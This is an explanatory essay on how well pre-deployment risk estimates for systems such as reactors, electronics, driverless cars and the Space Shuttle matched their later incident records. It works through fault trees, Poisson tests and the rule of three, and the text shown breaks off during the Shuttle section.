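# How well pre-deployment risk estimates for novel automated systems matched their later incident records

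## What does it take to check a risk estimate?

A risk estimate is a number, or a range of numbers, for how often a system will fail or cause harm, made before the outcome is known. Engineers have produced such estimates for nuclear reactors, rockets, aircraft, medical machines and driverless cars, and AI companies have begun to produce them for language models. Regulators use them to decide whether a system may enter service, and designers use them to find weak points. A system's incident record consists of the incidents people count after deployment and the amount of use in which those incidents happened. Checking an estimate against this record takes some probability theory, and quite often the record is too short to show how good the estimate was.

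### Estimates, targets and sales claims

A safety target is the rate a system must meet. The best-known target, for civil aircraft, is fewer than one "catastrophic failure condition" per billion hours of operation. This figure expresses what regulators will tolerate, not a prediction based on examining an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a 10% chance of any such failure. They do not find the target unreasonable, because an aircraft has many critical systems that could each fail.

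A risk estimate is hard to check when people repeat a target as if it were a finding. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s Airbus was selling fly-by-wire, in which computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces of the aircraft, as a safe option with a one-in-a-billion probability of catastrophic failure per flight. His colleague Bev Littlewood started asking, "how exactly did you turn that requirement into a claimed fact?" If such a system later fails more often than that, it has missed its target. To judge whether a prediction has also failed, a reader needs to know whether anyone made one and what analysis it was based on.

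At certification, an assessor checks that the risk estimate is below the target. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) gives an example in which the limit is one dangerous fault per million flight hours and the estimate is 0.8 per million. The system passes, but a true rate 25% above the estimate would put it at the limit, so passing is meaningful only if the estimate is accurate to within that margin.

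Risk estimates and incident records are usually rates, meaning the number of events divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of use during which events are counted, such as flight hours, miles, reactor-years or conversation turns. Three crashes in ten thousand miles is a far worse record than three in ten billion. Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary* restricts exposure time to the period in which the event could occur, which is why reactor analysts often count only the years in which a reactor is running. The unit can matter too. Flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest a rate per flight instead of per hour. For an emergency shut-down system, which acts only when something else goes wrong, the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand.

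The expected number of events is the estimated rate multiplied by the exposure. The error factor is the larger of the predicted and observed rates divided by the smaller. It means little without the direction of the error, because an estimate that is ten times too low needs the opposite remedy from one that is ten times too high.

### How a fault tree produces a number

A system that has never run has no record of its own, so analysts usually estimate its risk from a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that could cause an unwanted event.

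Take an invented storage tank that a controller fills automatically. The event at the top of the tree is an overflow. Two things must happen together: the controller fails to stop filling, and a separate cut-off fails as well. The cut-off has a level sensor and a shut-off valve, and it fails if either of them does. Suppose that experience with similar equipment supplies these figures:

- the controller overfills the tank 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years;
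- the sensor fails to respond on 1 demand in 100;
- the valve fails to close on 2 demands in 100.

The cut-off works only if both its parts work, so it fails with probability 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 0.03. Multiplying this by the 0.1 overfillings a year gives about 0.003 overflows a year, or one about every 335 years.

Now suppose the designer fits two sensors and two valves, and only one of each has to work. Both sensors fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and both valves with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The cut-off then fails on about 0.0005 of demands, and the tree yields one overflow in 20,000 years. This figure is calculated rather than observed, and the calculation is valid only if the paired parts fail independently. Suppose instead that one failure in ten takes out both members of a pair, perhaps because the same technician made the same mistake on each.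 Each part is as reliable as before, but the tank now overflows once in about 2,900 years, about seven times as often as estimated.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), sometimes called quantitative risk assessment, does this for a whole installation. The analyst lists the accident sequences, assigns each a probability and adds up the probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the method to assess what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. In the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a Level 1 assessment of a reactor gives the frequency of accidents that damage the core, and a Level 2 assessment extends this to the frequency of accidents that release radioactivity. The top number is the final total, as distinct from the component estimates. A sequence that nobody thought of adds nothing to the top number, however frequent it really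 is.

### Two records that look bad

Suppose that incidents do occur, and more of them than expected. Some excess is just luck. The Poisson distribution gives the size of the luck: if events happen independently and at a constant rate, and m of them are expected, then the probability of seeing exactly k is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1).

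The following two systems are invented. The maker of an automatic train door estimates one dangerous opening per 10 million hours. After 50,000 hours in service, the expected number of dangerous openings is 0.005, and two have occurred. The maker of a warehouse robot estimates one collision per 400,000 hours. After 300,000 hours, the expected number of collisions is 0.75, and three have occurred.

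The test asks how often a correct estimate would meet a record at least this bad. For the door, that means subtracting the probabilities of zero and one opening from 1, which leaves about 0.0000125, or one chance in 80,000. For the robot, the probabilities of zero, one and two collisions are 0.472, 0.354 and 0.133. They sum to 0.959, which leaves a chance of about 4%. Statisticians call this result a p-value. (It is not the probability that the estimate is right, though people often read it that way.)

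The door's record refutes its estimate. The observed rate is 400 times the predicted one, and although two events are far too few to measure a rate well, the uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time) runs from 0.24 to 7.2 expected openings, and even the low end is 48 times the estimate.

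The robot's record counts against its estimate but doesn't refute it. The observed figure is four times the predicted 0.75, but the equivalent interval runs from 0.62 to 8.8, which includes the prediction. If 25 makers all had sound estimates, on average one would still have a record this bad by chance, and someone may well choose to study that one. Prior confidence also matters. Someone who was 90% sure of the robot's estimate, and who compares it with the rival rate that best fits the record, should still be about 57% sure. If they were also 90% sure of the door's estimate, their confidence in it should fall to about 0.04%.

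Both calculations assume that events are independent, but incidents often are not. If one wiring fault caused both door openings, an analyst might fairly count them as a single event. If the estimate were correct, the probability of that event would still be only 0.5%. If two of the robot's three collisions were also counted as one, the probability for the robot would rise from 4% to 17%, which is hardly any evidence against its estimate.

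### When nothing has gone wrong

More often there are no incidents to count, and the question becomes how much comfort to take from that. With a true rate r per hour and n hours of use, the expected count is rn, and the Poisson formula puts the probability of no events at e^(−rn). Now look for the highest rate that could plausibly have stayed hidden. At the usual 95% confidence level, that is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

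e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 2.996, so r ≈ 3/n.

If a system runs for n hours without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event's hourly rate is about three divided by n. This rule of three applies equally to miles, flights or patients, and drug regulators rely on it to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial.

The bound is easy to misuse. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out that a reader also has to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. A clean record has no value if the study could not have detected the event. And 3/n is an upper bound, so the real rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that when people use the bound as a frequency, side effects that nobody saw in the trials can be listed as more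 common than they are.

Under the rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the aircraft target of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. One copy running continuously would need about 342,000 years. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in Littlewood and Strigini's illustration would need about thirty times its 30-year life. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

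Cars accumulate exposure faster, but people are fairly safe drivers, so driverless cars would have to travel a long way to show that they are as safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that they match that rate, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by the rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report was published, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles.

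That is the easiest version of the task, since it requires a record with no deaths and shows only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Even cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only about a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked two harder questions, and repeated each calculation for injuries and crashes.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
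|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive the miles in the bottom row for deaths. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the figure would rise to 215 billion miles. These totals are on the low side, because the calculation treats the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, when it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. The totals for injuries and crashes are much smaller. Researchers can therefore test an estimate against common events within a few years, but mostly can't do so for the rare events that people care about most.

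### Why software is so hard to vouch for

The billion-hour target for aircraft excludes software faults. The industry's guidance on aviation software also set no numerical limit for errors, on the grounds that no available method could support one with enough confidence. Two papers from 1993 explain why.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli first considered plain testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system should have a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure is ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and budgets rarely cover more than ten copies.

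Software improves as programmers find and fix its faults, a process known as reliability growth. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates assume that the trend holds over a range where nobody has observed it.

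Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in a real command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the frequent faults early, leaving many rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

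Another hope was redundancy, as in the tank with two sensors. Separate teams write three versions of the program, and the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion. But the failures may not be independent, because the teams are solving the same problem and some inputs are hard for all of them. In the best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ordinary testing also can't show that some better set of versions is independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and a tester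 who then assumed independence would put the risk hundreds of times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then watches it run for some number of hours without failing, can give even odds that it will run for the same number again without failing. Even odds on a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion hours of observation. (The rule of three requires three billion because it uses 95% confidence.) Stronger conclusions need other evidence, such as the developer's past success, but that evidence is weak too. If a method has produced ten good systems out of ten, the same reasoning gives the eleventh about a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Combining several such sources helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. In their view, a program might be that reliable, but nobody would know until it had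 been used a great deal.

There are exceptions, because how much testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence available. Butler and Finelli concede that testers would need only a little over a year to verify a system that handles one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight controller, however, takes ten or more inputs every second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that it is practical in all. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulation is faithful and whether the checking program can recognise a wrong answer. They also deny having set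 a fixed numerical limit, although some who cite them suppose they did.

Where testing cannot support a risk estimate, the estimate depends on an argument, which can be wrong. In a hypothetical example from Strigini, 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of one in ten million per flight, and the other 10% have a probability of one in a hundred. A passenger who cannot tell which kind a new model is faces a risk of about one in a thousand. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the analysis was wrong, and refining the one-in-ten-million figure would not reduce that chance. Safe operation under close monitoring does reduce it, which is another reason to keep a record of how the system performs in use.

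### Three kinds of comparison

The most direct check compares the top number with the accident record. This tests everything at once, including failures the analysts never imagined. It can refute an estimate decisively, as with the train door, but it is very poor at confirming one. Rae and colleagues give the example of a plant with an estimated rate of one accident in a million years that runs for forty years without any. They call this negligible evidence that the estimate was right. If the true rate were a hundred times higher, the plant would still have a 99.6% chance of the same clean record. Pooling many plants helps somewhat. A hundred plants with forty clean years each would lower the rule-of-three bound to one accident in about 1,300 years, assuming the plants are similar enough to count as one population.

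Component estimates are easier to check, because pumps, valves and sensors fail often enough to count. Rae and colleagues found only a small number of studies that compare estimates directly with outcomes, and those necessarily deal with such frequent events. A good match shows that the inputs were sound and that the analysts knew their equipment, but not that they combined the inputs correctly. In the tank with shared failures, years of maintenance records would have confirmed the figure for every sensor and valve even though the overall estimate was seven times too low. NRC analysts also feed observed failure rates into later assessments, so a match counts as a successful prediction only if the estimate came before the data.

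The remaining option is to compare the early estimate with a retrospective one, which uses later knowledge to recalculate what the risk was at the time. This works even where accidents are too few to count, because the later analysts can draw on near misses, inspections and faults found in service. If they conclude that the risk was a hundred times higher than first estimated, at least one of the two figures is badly wrong, and the later analysts had more evidence. But their figure also comes from a model, which may leave out the same things as the original. Separate teams can also produce widely different estimates for the same plant, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the teams. The recalculation must also describe the system as it was at the time of the original estimate. A figure for the repaired and improved version mixes the error in that estimate with later gains in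 reliability, and makes an over-optimistic forecast look better than it was.

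## How accurate are predictions of equipment failure?

Radio receivers and aircraft engine controllers, like pumps and valves, break down often enough to test a prediction. They also give a fairer sample than disasters do, because researchers usually choose such equipment for its well-kept records, not because it caused an accident.

### Adding up the parts

Engineers usually begin with a parts-count prediction. They look up a failure rate for each kind of part and adjust it for the part's quality and surroundings. They then add up the results, assuming that the equipment stops working if any one part fails.

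Take an invented circuit board:

| Part | Number | Failures per million hours, each | Failures per million hours, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Capacitors | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Resistors | 100 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Connector | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The board should fail twice per million hours. Engineers usually give the inverse of this rate, the mean time between failures, which here is 500,000 hours. That figure assumes the board is in a quiet room. If the engineer multiplies every rate by five for use in a vehicle, the mean time falls to 100,000 hours. If the chips are also of ordinary commercial grade, and this calls for another factor of ten on their rate, the chips contribute 50 failures per million hours and everything else contributes 5, so the mean time falls to about 18,000 hours. Most of the predicted failure rate then depends on one judgement about the quality of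 the chips. A fleet of 200 boards running for a year would test that judgement, since the engineer should expect about 18 failures without the chip penalty and 96 with it.

Once the designers know the voltages and temperatures, they can refine the estimate with a part-stress prediction. For one common type of transistor, this means multiplying a base rate by five factors for temperature, power rating, voltage, quality and environment. If each factor is 50% too high, the predicted failure rate is 7.6 times what it should be.

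The best-known source of these rates is a US military handbook, MIL-HDBK-217. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015), published with a National Research Council report on defence systems, traces the handbook's origins to work on vacuum tubes. The handbook's compilers fitted curves to failure data from the field, so the rates describe parts that had been in use long enough to have failure records. The 1965 edition gave all integrated circuits of the standard type the same rate, 0.4 failures per million hours. When engineers later extended a formula for small memory chips to chips with sixteen times the capacity, it gave a mean time between failures of 13 seconds.

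Engineers still use the handbook. *Embedded Readout Electronics R&D for the Large PMTs in the JUNO Experiment* (2020), on the electronics of a neutrino detector in China, uses it as a baseline but warns that it predicts too many failures for components whose manufacture has improved a lot in recent years.

### Predictions against field records

The most useful early check comes from the US Air Force. In *Reliability Prediction and Demonstration for Ground Electronic Equipment*, Bellinger, Pittler and Shelton (1968) collected field records for 216 transmitters, receivers, computers and displays of 36 types. Together they ran for about 3.75 million hours and failed about 12,400 times. For 26 types or combinations of types, the researchers also had the contractor's early prediction, made by counting parts or by comparison with similar equipment.

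Only four of the 26 predictions were within a factor of two of the observed rate, and the median error factor was about 3.5. Most of the errors were pessimistic. All eight types of receiver failed less often than predicted, by factors of 2.1 to 6.9. But all four types of transmitter failed two to three times as often as predicted, mainly because of their power tubes. The worst prediction, for a camera projector, implied about two failures in 1,830 hours of use. There were 28, far more than chance would explain.

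The errors can also cancel out, which makes the total look accurate. Multiplying each predicted rate by the hours of use gives about 3,600 expected failures for the transmitters and 7,100 for the receivers. The transmitters failed 9,140 times and the receivers 1,398 times. Yet the combined totals, about 10,600 predicted and 10,500 observed, differ by only 1%.

Each unit had already run for roughly 8,000 to 10,000 hours before its record began, so the records omit early faults and make the equipment look more reliable than it would have when new. But they also include breakdowns from poor design and poor maintenance, which the prediction methods mostly ignored. Bellinger's team pointed out that without those breakdowns, the predictions would have looked even more pessimistic.

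Dividing the predicted failure rates by four would have brought 81% of them within a factor of two of the actual rates, excluding the transmitters and the projector. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the divisor using the same equipment they tested it on. The correction would also have made the transmitter predictions four times worse.

Bellinger and colleagues then made new predictions for 34 pieces of equipment, using MIL-HDBK-217 and the Air Force's own newly revised part-stress method. The equipment was already in service, so this tested the methods rather than forecasts made before deployment. With the Air Force method, and assuming high-grade parts, 12 of the 34 predicted failure rates were within a factor of two of the observed rates. Thirteen were more than twice the observed rate, and nine were half of it or less. Assuming low-grade parts raised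 the predicted rates roughly tenfold.

Across all 34 pieces of equipment, the correlations between different methods' predictions were about 0.9, but those between predictions and observed reliability were only 0.2 to 0.5. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none.) Similar answers from two analysts using similar tables are therefore weak evidence that either is right. For digital equipment, the high-grade predictions had a much higher correlation with observed reliability, 0.96, even though the equipment lasted on average about four times as long as predicted.

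### Later electronics

Peter and colleagues gathered later comparisons from the published literature. One set covers 14 products, among them aircraft controllers, computer boards and office workstations, with predictions from the handbook or methods like it. Twelve lasted longer than predicted, and the median error factor was about four. (In their text, Peter and colleagues describe the gap for workstations and servers as three orders of magnitude, but the figures they tabulate give factors of 7.5 to 11.8.)

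Another set comes from a 1987 test of candidate designs for a US military radio, where most of the predictions instead overestimated reliability. Nine vendors had predicted mean times between failures of 811 to 3,080 hours. The observed times ranged from 51 to 6,903 hours, and six of the nine radios failed more than twice as often as predicted. Two vendors had both predicted 2,000 hours, but their radios averaged 624 and 51 hours between failures.

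| Equipment | Predictions | Within a factor of two | Predicted failure rate too high | Predicted failure rate too low | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground electronics, early predictions | 26 | 4 | 17 | 5 | 14 times too low |
| Ground electronics, fresh predictions | 34 | 12 | 13 | 9 | 26.5 times too high |
| Aircraft and commercial electronics | 14 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 12 times too high |
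| Military radios | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 39 times too low |

The two rows for ground electronics are the better guide to typical errors, because Bellinger's team picked equipment that had parts lists and failure records. Peter and colleagues were arguing that the handbook should be abolished, and they drew on studies that had found fault with it.

A 2013 survey by a US Army analysis agency compared predicted and demonstrated mean time between failures for whole defence systems, including missile launchers, communications devices and aviation training systems. The predicted time was longer than the demonstrated time in every case, by factors of 1.2 to 218.

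Predictions were too pessimistic for a circuit board and too optimistic for a missile launcher, probably because the handbook makes two errors with opposite effects. Its part failure rates lag behind improvements in manufacturing, so they tend to be too high. But it counts only part failures, and systems also fail because of bad design, faulty assembly, software and mishandling. Peter and colleagues cite two surveys of electronic systems in which parts caused only 22% and 16% of failures. If those shares are typical, even a perfect prediction of part failures would put the system's failure rate about 4.5 or 6 times too low. The outdated rates may matter more for a single board, and the missing causes probably matter more for a large system. The radio vendors were also competing for a contract, and the test can't show how much that contributed to their optimism.

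Defenders of the handbook have said that it was never meant to predict reliability in the field. The evidence that it is useful for comparing designs is poor, although in principle it could be, since an error that affects every design equally leaves their order unchanged. The 2013 survey found that the predictions could not support comparisons between systems. For the nine radios, the rank correlation between predicted and observed times is about 0.5, which could easily be chance in so small a sample. The radio that performed best had only the fourth-best prediction.

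Peter and colleagues also object to the handbook's assumption that a part's failure rate stays constant. Defective parts tend to fail early, and sound ones eventually wear out, so the rate often falls and later rises. They would replace the handbook with "physics of failure", which models the processes that break a part, such as the cracking of solder as it repeatedly heats and cools. Such a model should at least tell a designer what to change. However, their paper doesn't compare any physics-of-failure predictions with field records, so their case for the replacement is much weaker than their case against the handbook. In a 2008 survey, 80% of respondents still used the handbook.

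There may be even less evidence for software. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2025) reported reading many papers on software reliability without finding one that compared the predicted time to the next fault with the actual time. Researchers instead fitted curves to faults that had already happened, and a curve that fits old faults well may still be bad at forecasting new ones. This was one reader's search, and Jones asked others for counterexamples.

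### Testing the component figures for a reactor

Predictions for reactors are also hard to check because safety equipment is mostly idle. A backup pump may have only a few dozen recorded demands, and the risk assessment usually gives a range for its failure probability. Martz and Picard (1998), in *On comparing PRA results with operating experience*, devised a test that allows for uncertainty in both the operating record and the prediction. They applied it at 11 American boiling water reactors, to the system that injects water while reactor pressure is still high.

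A single estimated probability can be tested with the same reasoning as the Poisson test for incident counts. Suppose a pump's estimated chance of failing to start is 5%, and it then fails on four of 20 demands. If the estimate is correct, the chance of four or more failures is 1.6%, so the record is evidence against the estimate.

If the assessors were less sure, and thought that 1% and 9% were equally likely, the average would still be 5%. Martz and Picard calculate the chance of the record under each possible value and average the results, giving more weight to the values the assessors thought more likely. At 1%, four or more failures in 20 would be almost impossible. At 9%, they would happen about 10% of the time. The average of these two chances is about 5%, so the same four failures are now only borderline evidence against the assessment.

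Allowing for the uncertainty in an estimate is fair to assessors who admit what they don't know, but an estimate with a wide enough range can match almost any operating record. A match is therefore impressive only if the original range was narrow. Martz and Picard also required estimates to be tested against operating data that the assessment had not used.

### From parts to the top number

Even if every component figure in a risk assessment were accurate to within a factor of three or four, about as good as the typical prediction for electronics, the overall estimate could be much further off. In a parts count, the analyst adds failure rates, so an overestimate for one part can offset an underestimate for another. In a fault tree, the analyst multiplies probabilities wherever several safeguards must all fail, so errors in the same direction compound. If an accident requires three independent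 safeguards to fail, and each fails 3.5 times as often as predicted, the accident is about 43 times as likely as the analyst estimated.

Even that assumes the safeguards fail independently. As with the storage tank, an analyst can't test this assumption using records for single parts. The test would need many records of parts failing together, and a well-designed plant produces very few.

Expert judgement has to fill the gaps in maintenance records, and it tends to be weakest there. Rae and Alexander (2017) review evidence from several disciplines in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* and conclude that experts plausibly deserve special trust about risk only where they understand a local chain of cause and effect. An engineer may know exactly how a valve corrodes and sticks but have no special insight into how it will interact with a tired operator, a misleading gauge and a half-finished repair.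 A core-melt estimate for a reactor depends on both kinds of knowledge, but maintenance records can check only the knowledge of how individual parts fail.

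## How did estimates for reactors, rockets and the Space Shuttle fare?

Engineers developed PRA largely on reactors and spacecraft, and these systems have the longest records for checking its overall risk estimates. In the NASA presentation *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, Boyer (2018) reports that Boeing and Bell Labs devised fault trees around 1960 to study launch systems for nuclear weapons. NASA tried risk assessment on the Apollo Moon programme and gave it up, and the nuclear industry adopted it in the 1970s. Reactors are only partly automated. Operators can misread a gauge or switch off a safety system, so a reactor's record also tests analysts' assumptions about human behaviour.

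Harry Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA's analysts gave the Apollo programme less than a 5% chance of success. The head of the agency feared that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Six of the seven attempts to land on the Moon then succeeded, and no astronaut died in space, although a fire on the launch pad had already killed three. Jones believes that Apollo succeeded because its engineers knew how dangerous it was and worked so hard on safety. If so, the estimate may have been fair for a spacecraft built without that extra work.

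### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published an analysis of a hypothetical reactor accident that would kill 3,400 people. Its estimate of the likelihood of such an accident, about one in a million per reactor-year, came from a poll of experts. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that opponents of nuclear power seized on the number of deaths, and that the Commission made refuting the analysis a priority.

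The Commission then sponsored a full risk assessment, which appeared as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people over three years. They looked for ways a reactor's fuel could overheat and melt, which can happen even after shutdown because the radioactive fuel keeps producing heat. They studied two groups of accidents. In one, a pipe breaks, the cooling water escapes and the emergency cooling also fails. In the other, a disturbance forces the reactor to shut down, and either the shutdown system or the system that removes the remaining heat fails. The study's overall estimate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

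There was too little operating experience to check this estimate at the time. American reactors of the kind the team studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which by the rule of three showed only that the rate was below about one per 67 reactor-years.

### Counting the melted cores

The usual comparison of predicted and actual reactor accident rates comes from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents in which fuel melted: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. Other ways of counting give different results.

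| What counts | Melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Times the predicted rate | Chance of so many melts if the estimate was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reactors, Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 4% |
| All reactors, Fukushima as three cores | 5 | 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.6 | 0.1%, if independent |
| US reactors only | 1 | about 3,800 | 1 in 3,800 | 5 | 17% |
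| All reactors, up to Chernobyl | 2 | about 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 | 2% |
| All reactors, after Chernobyl | 1 | about 11,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1.8 | 43% |

The top row nearly matches the invented warehouse robot example, with about 0.75 events expected and three observed. This is evidence against the estimate but does not refute it.

At Fukushima, one tsunami cut off cooling to three neighbouring reactors. Benjamin and colleagues count this as one accident because there was one initiating event. (They describe the damage as two reactors and a fuel pool, but it was three reactor cores.) The prediction was a rate per reactor, so counting five melted cores is the more literal comparison. But the 0.1% in the table then means little, because three of the five melts had the same cause.

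The American row matches the study's scope best because Rasmussen's team assessed only American water-cooled reactors. Its total reactor-years are a rough sum of the 200 before the study, about 300 more by 1980, and those from about 100 plants running from then until the end of 2012. The error factor of five is very uncertain because it is based on a single accident.

The error factor of ten for the early years depends on ending the count at an accident, which makes almost any record look worse. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the risk really was higher in the early years, and they put the total risk in 1975 at four to ten times the prediction. They may be right, since the industry changed a great deal after Three Mile Island. But if the rate had never changed, two or more of the three accidents would still have fallen in the first 4,000 reactor-years about 17% of the time. The full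 count has the same bias to a lesser degree, because it ends less than two years after Fukushima. The world's reactors add a little over 400 reactor-years each year, so ten more years without a core melt would lower the error factor from four to about three.

### Was the reactor estimate wrong?

The causes of the accidents are better evidence against the estimate than their number. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate instruments for diagnosing the fault, and Benjamin and colleagues note that Rasmussen's team had left this out when calculating how often emergency cooling would fail. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that no risk analysis covered at the time. If two of the three accidents had causes the analysts hadn't included, the overall estimate was probably too low, even if the probabilities they did include were sound.

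The estimate's defenders can reply that the study never claimed to cover Soviet graphite reactors like Chernobyl. Without Chernobyl, the observed rate is a little under three times the prediction. They can also point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's stated uncertainty, a factor of five in either direction for the accident probabilities in its charts. Applied to core melts, that gives a range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000, which includes the usual figure of one in 5,000.

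Critics were already attacking that range before Chernobyl. The Lewis Committee, a review panel, concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, disputed this by comparing the estimate with the records of three groups of reactors: American water-cooled reactors, similar reactors worldwide, and the worldwide group plus the US Navy's reactors. It concluded that the central estimate could not be more than four times too low. The result depends partly on which reactors are included. Naval reactors add many years of safe operation, but they differ from power stations in design and operation.

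The estimate was probably a few times too low. It could have been right, but it can't have been a hundred times too low, because that would have meant about 75 accidents. The earlier poll of experts did much worse. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactivity, and two such releases in 15,080 reactor-years is about 130 times the rate the experts estimated. The comparison is rough, because neither accident followed the sequence the experts had been asked about, but listing accident sequences and adding up their probabilities seems to have worked far better than asking experts for one overall estimate. According to Boyer, the study went unused until Three Mile Island, when it gave insights into the accident that were hard to get any other way.

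### Predictions for the Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights killed their crews. Challenger broke up during launch in 1986, on the 25th flight, after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in 2003, on the 113th flight, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch.

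| Source of the estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle, per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.14 to 0.014 | 15 to 150, too low |
| Weatherwax, 1983 | about 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 1.9, too high |
| NASA management, by 1986 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1,500, too low |
| NASA's working engineers, by 1986 | about 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 1.5, too low |
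| NASA, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 1.0 | 1.9, too low |
| NASA, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 | 3.5, too low |

The Shuttle's record refutes management's estimate as decisively as the train door's record refuted its maker's. If the chance of a loss had been one in 100,000 per flight, the probability of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. Even at the highest risk estimated by Wiggins, a consulting firm, that probability would have been less than 1%.

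The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he pointed out that at management's estimated failure rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He asked where the figure came from. A 1985 NASA document argued that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The figure may therefore have begun as a safety target, like Airbus's one in a billion. But NASA used it as a risk estimate in a safety analysis, so it is fair to judge it as one.

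That analysis was done to estimate the chance of an accident that would scatter plutonium from a spacecraft NASA planned to launch. According to Harry Jones, the first study found from launch records that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA then set those records aside and used "engineering judgment" to assume a failure probability of one in 1,000, or even one in 10,000. The Wiggins estimate was in the same range.

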